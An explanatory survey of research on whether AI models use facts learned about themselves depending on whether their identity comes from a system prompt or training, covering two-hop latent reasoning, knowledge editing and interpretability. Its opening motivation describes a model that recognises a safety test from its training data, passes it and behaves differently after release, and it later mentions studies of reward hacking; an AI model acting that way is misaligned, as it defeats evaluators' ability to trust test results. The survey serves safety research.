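# Identity in the system prompt or in the weights: how each affects a model's use of what it has learned about itself

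## What it means for a model to know which AI it is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and companies offer these models to the public as named assistants. Developers train them on text that includes a good deal of writing about AI assistants, such as research papers, news stories and official accounts of how a model should behave. A model can therefore learn in training that an assistant called X behaves in a certain way. Whether it behaves that way depends on whether it identifies as X. X is a prompted identity if the model gets the name from a line placed before the conversation, such as "You are X". Developers can also train a model to give the name X when nothing in the context suggests it, which makes X a trained identity.

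Most interest in the question comes from people who test AI systems for safety. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that faces a safety test and recalls how the test works from papers in its training data. To use this knowledge, the model also has to connect the papers with its own situation. It could then pass the test on its first attempt and behave differently after release.

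### Weights, context and hops

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. Its context is the text it can read while it answers, and this text doesn't change the weights. The context includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator usually places before the conversation. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that a chat template turns the list of messages, each with its role (system, user or assistant), into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For many models, the template also adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The model therefore receives the words "You are X" as a few tokens near the start of a document that it is about to continue. It had to learn in training that "you" means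 whoever writes the assistant's turns.

A hop is one step from a thing to a fact about it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", which takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the item that links the hops but isn't named in the question. If a model writes down that the performer is John Lennon before it answers, that written reasoning is its chain of thought. If it has to answer "Yoko Ono" straight away, it must identify Lennon and get from him to Ono inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the bridge entity inside a model and found that the internal state at the fifth layer already pointed strongly to it. Models often get latent two-hop questions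 wrong, but *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* documents recent models answering them using facts learned in ordinary training.

Out-of-context reasoning is a related idea with more than one definition. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has reasoned out of context in Evans's sense, because the intermediate step, that Swift was born in 1989, appears nowhere in the text. Berglund and colleagues had earlier emphasised the model's use of facts that it learned in training and that the prompt does not state. Their emphasis suits the question of identity better, since a system prompt can supply one of the two facts a model needs and leave the other in the weights.

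To study what a model does with a learned fact, researchers can use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on generated documents that assert a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then ideas for individual documents, then writes and revises them. The model under study trains on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts, which help keep it from bringing up the claim when nobody has asked about it.

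### Pangolin and the weather

Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on sentences about fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German and is made by a company called Latent AI. The sentence "The Pangolin AI answers in German" is a description, meaning a statement learned in training about how a named AI, or AI in general, behaves. No training document shows Pangolin speaking German. Suppose a user then asks in English what the weather is like today. A model that takes itself to be Pangolin and applies the description replies "Es ist sonnig". Otherwise, it will most likely reply in English. This example is useful because the two outcomes are easy to tell apart and a model is unlikely to answer an English question in German by accident.

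To reply in German, the model has to determine that it is Pangolin and that Pangolin replies in German. The name is the bridge entity between these two hops. The model then has to act on this, which is a separate step. Berglund and colleagues found that even their smallest models could recall a description, but that acting on one was harder. The information for each of the two hops can come from the context or the weights.

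| | Description in context | Description in weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity in context** | No lookup. The prompt contains both "You are Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German". | One lookup: from the name Pangolin, which the prompt supplies, to answering in German. |
| **Identity in weights** | One lookup: the model's own name, which it must match to the Pangolin in the prompt. | Two lookups: from itself to the name Pangolin, then from Pangolin to answering in German. |

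Prompted and trained identity differ most in the right-hand column. When the system prompt is "You are Pangolin", it gives the model the same name that appeared in the description it learned. When the prompt is empty and the name was trained in, the user's question about the weather contains nothing that resembles "Pangolin" or "German", so the model has to retrieve its name without a cue and then use the name to retrieve the habit.

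Chain of thought removes much of this difference. Once the model has written "I am Pangolin", the name is in the context, and the model needs only one lookup to recall what it has learned about Pangolin, just as it would if the system prompt had given the name. Berglund and colleagues included this kind of reasoning in some of their training examples, where a chatbot called Oryx first reasons that it is Oryx and must therefore respond in French, and then does so.

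Some models may also need fewer than two lookups. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) distinguishes retrieving facts one after another at answer time from combining them during training, after which the model only needs to retrieve the combined fact. A model with a trained identity might therefore learn "I answer in German" directly, without having to retrieve its name first. If a model first encounters its name in a system prompt, training can hardly have combined that name with other facts.

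Putting an identity in the system prompt is not just an easier substitute for training it into the weights. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told a false fact in its system prompt used it in related tasks, much as a model trained on the fact through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did, but abandoned it far more readily when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), an ordinary model that went along with such a fact almost always mentioned where it had got it. Both papers deal with false claims about the outside world, so they apply to descriptions of an AI only by analogy.

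Conclusions on this subject rest largely on analogy, because no large controlled study appears to have held the model and the description fixed and varied only whether the name comes from the prompt or the weights. Even Berglund and colleagues' tests with the name in the prompt differ slightly from telling a model "You are Pangolin". Their default prompt addresses a question to Pangolin and ends with "Pangolin:", and the model continues the text. A model can succeed at that by predicting what a character called Pangolin would write, without taking itself to be anyone.

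### Knowing about X and knowing that one is X

Berglund and colleagues illustrate self-locating knowledge with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes with extreme amnesia and reads about the actor Brad Pitt in a newspaper. He learns several things about Pitt but does not know that he is Pitt. If he reads that Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe health issue, he will not look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Pitt.

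The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) includes several older philosophical stories like this one. In John Perry's, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. However much he reads, he still does not know who or where he is. By the same reasoning, another ten thousand documents about Pangolin would teach a model more about Pangolin but might not make it any more likely to answer in German.

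Another of Perry's cases comes closer to what a system prompt does. Two hikers both believe that one of them, John, is being attacked by a bear. John curls up into a ball and the other man runs for help. They agree about what is happening, but each has a different belief about which hiker he is. One can set up the same contrast with a single network by giving it the system prompt "You are Pangolin" in one conversation and "You are Aardvark" in another (in the same experiments, Aardvark replies with a country's international calling code). The network has the same weights in both conversations, so what it has learned about the two chatbots is also the same. If it answers in German only in the first conversation, the difference comes from the line telling it which chatbot it is.

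In an appendix Berglund and colleagues try to turn self-locating knowledge into something one could test. A model *M* knows a proposition, on their definition, if it outputs "Yes" to every input that asks whether the proposition is true. They then write *R*(*y*|*x*) for the reward that *M* gets for output *y* on input *x*, and require, for every *x*:

if *M* knows that *ŷ* = argmax_*y* *R*(*y*|*x*), then *M*(*x*) = *ŷ*

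Under this definition, a model knows which AI it is if it produces the highest-reward output whenever it knows which output that is. The paper does not claim that this is a particularly good formalization, and a model that knew exactly what it was but had no interest in reward would fail it. The definition is useful because it separates what a model says about itself from how it acts. A model could answer "Pangolin" to every question about its name and still discuss the weather in English after learning that Pangolin speaks another language. A correct answer to "Who are you?" is therefore weak evidence that the model will use what it has learned about Pangolin.

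The comparison with Pitt is imperfect because an operator can write any name into a system prompt, while Pitt is Brad Pitt whatever anybody tells him. *Forty Questions* (2026) suggests that a new name changes little about the underlying model. Its method identifies a model by comparing the model's one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. Fourteen models answered 31 questions with the system prompt "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." When each question was asked four times, the method still identified the right model in 91% of cases, against 100% with no system prompt. With fewer answers, the persona lowered accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, so it does alter what a model writes. An outsider's ability to recognise the network under the name Ava does not mean that the network recognises itself.

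### An AI, a developer, a model name

A model can know which AI it is more or less exactly. Its prompt or training may tell it only that it is an AI, or also its developer, its model family, or even its exact model name. It can know the less specific facts without the more specific ones. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Models can also be wrong about their developer. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to unsettle models' accounts of themselves. When models claimed to come from another organization, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

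Descriptions also come at each of these levels. A paper on how laboratories test language models describes AI in general. A sentence such as "Latent's assistants answer in German" would describe all of one developer's assistants. Other descriptions name a product. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from Anthropic, used training documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack (score well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) without demonstrating it. Training on these documents could increase or decrease the behaviour. Researchers at some developers now train models on such material deliberately. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models synthetic documents about their own Model Spec, a statement of how the model should behave, and found that two models with identical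 later alignment training could adopt different values depending on the Spec.

The counts in the table hold when the identity and the description are equally specific. Suppose the description concerns Pangolin and the system prompt reads only "You are Latent's AI assistant". The identity is in the context, but the model still has to make two lookups, from Latent to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German. Berglund and colleagues used similar indirect labels, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window", in the harder version of their test, and scores were much lower. To use a description of AI assistants in general, by contrast, the model only has to take itself to be one and doesn't need a name.

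Even when the weights contain a fact linking two grades, the model may be able to use it in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues report that training a model on a statement of the form "a is b" does not make it more likely to produce a when given b. A model that has learned "Latent AI makes Pangolin" may therefore be able to get from Latent to Pangolin but not from Pangolin to Latent. It would need the second step if the prompt gave its name as Pangolin and the description was about the developer.

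## How well models combine two facts, by where each fact is held

Models chain two lookups less reliably than they make one, so the extra lookup that a trained identity requires can matter. The size of the gap depends a great deal on where each fact is held and how the model learned it. Nearly all the measurements use facts about people, places and inventions, so they apply to an AI's identity only by analogy.

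### Two facts learned separately

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have read many sentences that mention both her and the song, and could then answer without retrieving Lennon. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 triplets of two people and a city, in which the first person is married to the second, who was born in the city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city named Showing. The researchers wrote every question and answer in 30 wordings so that a model would learn the fact and not just one sentence.

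To give the models practice at joining facts, they were also trained on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") for 450 of the triplets, both with and without written reasoning in the answers. For the other 243 triplets, they trained only on the single facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions appeared only in the test. The full training set had 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

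Balesni and colleagues tested four models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts perfectly, and most did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The loss was about the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions, so the models showed no sign of favoring the right city. Neither the practice questions nor two attempts to intervene inside the network helped.

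Suppose a developer finetunes a model to call itself Pangolin and, in separate documents, teaches it that Pangolin answers in German. This experiment suggests that the model will keep replying in English unless it first writes down its name. The result may not apply to real assistants, because each invented person in the experiment appeared in very few facts. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to combine facts, and a real assistant's name would appear in far more varied material.

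### Both facts in one document or one prompt

The same researchers then repeated the experiment, but put the two facts about each triplet in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace. Llama could then answer some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. It did about as well when a few irrelevant details about the couple (their heights, a shared love of climbing) separated the two facts. Its accuracy dropped when facts about three other triplets separated them, and fell to chance with ten, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

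It isn't clear that this counts as combining facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to go directly from one to the other, without going through Hay. The distinction may not matter much for predicting a model's behaviour. If training documents regularly mention an assistant's name and habits alongside the cues the model uses to recognise its own situation, the model may learn to go directly from those cues to the habits. It can't learn this direct link from documents that only describe Pangolin from the outside, without those cues.

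In another version, the researchers listed the facts in the prompt instead of finetuning the model on them, mixing the relevant triplet with ten others in random order. Llama again scored above zero. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared prompt and weights on a larger scale in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database, with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To test recall from the weights, they kept only chains where the model could answer a question about each fact separately. To test the prompt, they stated the facts under invented names, so the model could not answer from memory, and added sixteen decoy chains with the same relations. The models had to answer without reasoning.

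DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every question correctly when both facts were in the prompt, but between 37% and 64% when both were in the weights. The gap widened with longer chains. The models still got at least 94% right at three hops with the facts in the prompt, but 12% or less at four hops with the facts in the weights. They knew every fact separately, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

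Models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections between the 50 to 60 points of a random graph. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The two-step task is probably harder than following "director" and then "birth year", because each point can have several neighbours and the model has to rule out those it can reach in one step. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt includes distracting premises.

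The worst results come from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which tested models with 8 billion parameters after training on a trillion tokens. Each test consisted of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the facts. Yet Llama 3, which is the same size, answered some two-hop questions correctly in the Balesni experiment, and the models in *ImplicitHop* answered all of theirs correctly. The amount and kind of training, the wording and the amount of background text all seem to affect the results.

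Combining "You are Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German" is among the easiest tasks of this kind when both are in the system prompt. It might be harder if the prompt were long and described a dozen of a company's products. The perfect scores in *ImplicitHop* come from tests that put both facts in the prompt. They therefore don't show how often a model will use what it learned about Pangolin in training when the prompt gives only the name, which is the more interesting case for prompted identity.

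### One new fact and one old

In a further experiment, Balesni and colleagues tested a model with both facts in its weights but only one of them new. They finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented people's connections to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Llama had already learned in pretraining who created Scala and when. The researchers then asked it for the release year of Nadia's favourite programming language. They made 17 such datasets, each with around 20 new facts, covering 63 types of question in total. For each dataset they finetuned Llama three times, from different random starting points.

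Llama recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. Some of the shortfall from 100% therefore has nothing to do with joining facts, because a model that doesn't know when Scala came out can't give the release year of Nadia's favourite language either. If the two lookups succeeded or failed independently, the model would have both facts available for

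0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

or 64% of the questions. The calculation hardly depends on independence. If the model misses Nadia's language on at most 1% of questions, then it must have both facts on at least 65 − 1 = 64% of them, even if the two kinds of failure never coincide. It can't have both on more than 65%.

The gap of 44 percentage points between 64% and 20% is the accuracy Llama lost in combining the facts. It correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions for which it apparently had both facts. The true loss may be larger, since some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses. The models in *ImplicitHop* had every fact they needed, so by the same measure they lost 36 to 63 points on two-hop questions from memory.

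Llama's accuracy averaged 20%, but it varied substantially with the type of thing that linked the two facts and with the type of answer. The model came closer to doing well on a few kinds of question and failing the rest than to scoring 20% on every kind. Balesni and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they gave 19 commercial and open models two-hop questions about the real world. Many of the models scored zero in most categories when they couldn't reason in writing. An average over programming languages, countries and chemical elements is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can get from itself to "Pangolin" and from there to German.

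Llama's accuracy was zero when both facts were invented, and taking one of them from pretraining raised it to 20%. The difference is hard to explain. Balesni and colleagues found that it wasn't due to differences in learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases. For trained identity, the experiment corresponds to finetuning a model to take the name of an AI that it had already read about in pretraining.

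### A new fact in the prompt and an old one in the weights

The closest thing to a test of the mixed case comes from research on knowledge editing, which tries to update single facts in a model without retraining it. For example, researchers might edit a model to believe that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. Getting the model to repeat this is fairly easy, but getting it to change its answers to related questions, such as which league Messi plays in, is harder. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to measure them.

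Two of its six criteria use two-hop questions. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The question for Compositionality I is about the professions of Prince's siblings, so the model must start from the new fact and continue to an old one. For Compositionality II, the question is who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are, so the model must first use the old fact that Prince founded the label and then the new one. Editors can change the weights or state the new fact in the prompt. With two types of question, this gives four combinations, each with a counterpart for an AI's identity.

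| | New fact first, then an old one | Old fact first, then a new one |
|---|---|---|
| **New fact in the prompt** | The prompt says "You are Pangolin", and the model has already learned that Pangolin answers in German. | The model already has the name Pangolin, and the prompt says that Pangolin answers in German. |
| **New fact in the weights** | Finetuning gives the model the name Pangolin, and it has already learned that Pangolin answers in German. | The model already has the name Pangolin, and finetuning teaches it that Pangolin answers in German. |

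Cohen and colleagues tested three popular methods of editing weights on five language models. The methods were good at changing the fact itself but often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them, though it was still far from perfect. We would expect the prompt to work better if a model doesn't have to retrieve a fact from its weights when the fact is already in its context.

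The result has three limitations. The benchmark's ranking combines all six criteria, some of which reward a method for leaving other facts unchanged, so a method that alters the weights could rank lower without being any worse at two-hop questions. The editing methods also differ from ordinary training. Some make targeted changes to particular layers, whereas a developer training in an identity would normally use many documents or conversations. Finally, many of the edits were false by design (the capital of France becomes London, for instance), so the model already held a competing fact. An assistant with no previous name would not have that problem, though one with a well-established name might.

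A later paper, *RIPPLECOT* (2024), confirms that the two-hop questions are the hard ones, noting that edited models do worst on Compositionality I and II out of all the ripple effects that Cohen and colleagues defined. It also reports that performance generally falls as the number of hops rises, citing work by Zhong and colleagues, who tested edited models on questions with two, three and four hops.

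In one condition of *ImplicitHop*, Detkov and colleagues gave models the facts in the prompt under their real names, so every fact in the chain was available from both the prompt and the weights. A rough parallel is an assistant that has a trained identity and also reads its name in the system prompt. This condition doesn't test the mixed case, where one fact is in the prompt and the other is in the weights. Having both sources helped with the longest chains. At six hops, the models answered 36% to 71% of questions correctly, compared with 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone. For chains of two facts, the prompt alone already gave perfect scores, so adding the second source could not improve them.

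### When the old fact comes first

Nadia's favourite language was a new fact that led to an old one. The order is reversed when a developer gives a model its name early on and later trains it on documents about how it behaves, because the name is by then an old fact that leads to a new description. Balesni and colleagues did not test this order.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested whether a model can combine a new fact with one it learned in pretraining, when the new fact is needed first and when it is needed second. For the first case, they trained a model on facts like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. For the second, they trained it on facts like "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and then asked for the mayor of the city that contains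 the Sensoji temple, which the model had to recall from pretraining is in Tokyo. OLMo-7b, an open model, improved on both kinds of question after training only on the single facts.

This is encouraging for trained identity, because the temple question has the structure of the developer's case. But Feng and colleagues ranked all the possible answers in a dataset by the probability OLMo gave them and recorded the correct one's position, without reporting how often the top answer was right. If the right mayor moves from tenth place to third, the average rank improves even though the model would still name somebody else. The effect was also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and the researchers focused on the rates at which it appeared most reliably. Both datasets link people with cities, so they provide little evidence about other kinds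 of fact.

Experiments on small models trained from scratch are much less favourable to this order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. An eight-layer model trained on every individual fact and on many two-hop questions, which drew on 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop question. The model eventually learned to begin a chain with one of these unpractised facts and finish it with a practised one. When the unpractised fact came second, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model trained.

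*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a more specific result. The experiment removed certain facts from the second step of the training questions but left them in the first. The model then failed whenever a test question needed one of those facts as the second step, despite having trained on them as the first.

Not every study finds the first position easier. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), models that had seen a fact only in single-fact questions couldn't use it in either position. They could answer new two-hop questions only if each fact had appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. The model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* learned to use unpractised facts in the first position only late in training, so training length may explain part of the disagreement.

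*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also found that practice in combining facts was essential. Pretraining included two-hop combinations of facts about only one of two groups of people. In one version, the model then correctly answered 54% of two-hop questions about that group and 1% about the other, although it answered 75% of single-fact questions about the second group. When pretraining included no two-hop combinations, finetuning on two-hop questions raised accuracy to only 8% for the first group and left the second at chance.

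If these results applied fully to models trained on ordinary text, a model that had to retrieve its own name first couldn't use a newly trained description, at least until its training included some cases of doing both. Putting the name in the system prompt would remove the difficulty. But Llama used new facts about Nadia that had never appeared in any two-hop question, and OLMo made at least some progress with new facts in second position. Pretraining on natural language evidently helps in a way that training on these artificial worlds doesn't. How much it helps when the new fact comes second is still uncertain, because the favourable evidence consists of rankings in one narrow domain.

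### How much recent models have improved

Much of this work used models that are small or now old. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested larger models on facts from pretraining, with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
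| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. The filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more tokens to process before it replies. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% on two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. A model's ability to combine facts can therefore depend on what else is in the context, and tests with short prompts may underestimate it.

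A model tested on natural facts may have memorised the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that memorisation explains much, but not all, of the success on real-world questions. The new dataset reduces this risk by connecting things that people have little reason to mention together, such as Tesla's age and the periodic table. Its author also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The questions avoid phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model might treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for a score of 60%, but they can't rule it out for every question.

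There is also a small chance that Gemini 3 Pro's scores are too high. Users can't switch off its reasoning, so the author started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service reporting it. The choice of facts affected scores too. On facts that the author expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

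In one of two related tests, models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. The other test used similar facts, but models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Opus 4.5 dropped to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. Both models could recall two facts and add them, but they had much more trouble when they needed the result to look up something else. A model with a trained identity may need its own name in the same way, before it can look up other facts.

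## Why a second lookup often fails inside one forward pass

A model produces each token of its answer in a forward pass, a single trip through its layers from first to last. To answer a two-hop question immediately, it must do both lookups in one pass, and it can't start the second until the first has found the bridge entity. Researchers have proposed two main reasons why the second lookup often fails. The model may find the bridge entity too late in the pass, or it may represent it in a form that the remaining layers can't use for a lookup. Either problem could affect an assistant with a trained identity, because the bridge entity is then its own name.

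### Recalling a single fact

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and supplies much of the model's factual knowledge. If *x*(*i*, *n*) is the vector for token *i* after layer *n*, then

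*x*(*i*, *n*) = *x*(*i*, *n* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *n*) + *m*(*i*, *n*)

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the MLP. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token. Each layer depends only on the layers before it, so nothing that appears at layer 20 can reach layer 10 in the same pass.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). They found three steps. First, the MLPs in the early layers add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Then the rest of the sentence, which indicates what kind of fact is wanted, influences the vector at the final position. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses that vector to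 extract the owner from the information accumulated at the company's name.

To locate the steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. They also checked which words the vector at the end of a name pointed to most strongly. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject, though the prompts hadn't asked about most of them.

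Recall can be less orderly than this. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), several mechanisms contribute to an answer, and the model adds their contributions together. When a prompt asks which sport someone plays, some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) draw on the person's name, some on the words about sport, and some on both. Heads that draw on the name can also bring up attributes unrelated to the question.

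### When the bridge entity appears too late

Whether a model can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in one forward pass depends partly on where it stores each fact. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the fact about the song in its 20th layer and the fact about Lennon's marriage in its 10th. By the time the pass has retrieved Lennon, it is already past the layer where it could have retrieved Ono. If the model writes "John Lennon" instead, the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer is available for the second lookup.

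In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer from only part of the question, for example if it replied "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out when the vector at "Imagine" came to represent Lennon, they copied it into an unrelated prompt, in a place where the model would normally describe a named person or thing. They counted Lennon as present if the model then named him.

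In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average when the model answered correctly. The answer first appeared at layer 16.9, at the end of the question. We would expect this order if the model makes one lookup and then the other.

Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. Depending on the model, the researchers could still find the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these cases, so the models had often completed the first lookup. Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, shows most clearly how timing might explain the failure.

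| Average layer in Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first appears | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first passes to the end of the question | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer first appears, where it appears at all | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When Llama 3 8B failed, information apparently moved to the end of the question before the bridge entity was ready. But the middle row uses slightly different tests for correct and wrong answers. When the researchers blocked attention, they checked whether correct answers became wrong, but only whether wrong answers changed, which happens more easily. The evidence that the bridge entity appears later in failed cases is also mixed. It did so in four of the six models, by only 0.2 layers in one, and appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

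In a more direct test, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" lets earlier layers process a result that the model had computed only in later ones. It produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and on which token's vector they moved.

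These percentages are an upper limit on what extra time achieves, because a case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and nobody would know in advance which to use. Still, the successes show that the early layers often contained the missing knowledge and could use a vector from a later layer.

Models can also complete both steps within one forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku using features, which are internal units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with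 features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

They then tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain unless Haiku was using the state to find the capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a parallel shortcut that didn't rely on the state. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the Dallas example shows that such a circuit exists but not how common it is.

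Longer questions complicate the idea that models work through hops in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, using the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues. On the four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer could be decoded at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring up many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them. They found no such reversal for two-hop questions, the kind that matters for an assistant's name.

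### A name learned as an answer

If layer order were the only obstacle, models should do much better on newly learned facts than they do. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered evenly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time. In a 32-layer model, the chance that the second fact is in a strictly later layer than the first is

(1 − 1/32) / 2 ≈ 0.48

and it would be higher if the model stored some facts more than once. Yet their models' accuracy was at chance when both facts were invented and came from separate documents.

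They also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order across its layers. They first taught it the invented marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then taught it the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and repeated the whole sequence to reduce forgetting. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The test was imperfect because training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts, though it didn't destroy it. The result is still strong evidence that layer order isn't the whole explanation.

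The filler that helped recent models with two-hop questions adds no layers either. In those tests, published by Redwood Research, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler and with the number of times the prompt repeated the problem. Extra tokens give a model more positions to work at in parallel but no extra steps in sequence. The improvement therefore suggests that depth isn't the only limit on accuracy, though it doesn't show what the other limits are.

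Balesni and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they describe as speculation. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training adjusts its internal state so that it writes "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it has already read "Hay" in its input. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to use the state it built for writing "Hay" as if it had read the word. Training on separate facts never requires that state to resemble the one produced by reading "Hay". A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it.

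Their other intervention tried to make the model find the bridge entity at a chosen point. In questions about Russ's spouse, they took the vector at the last token of the phrase that described the spouse, in layer 10 of 32, and penalised the model if it didn't point to Hay. The full training objective was

*L* = *L*(language) + *c* × *L*(bridge)

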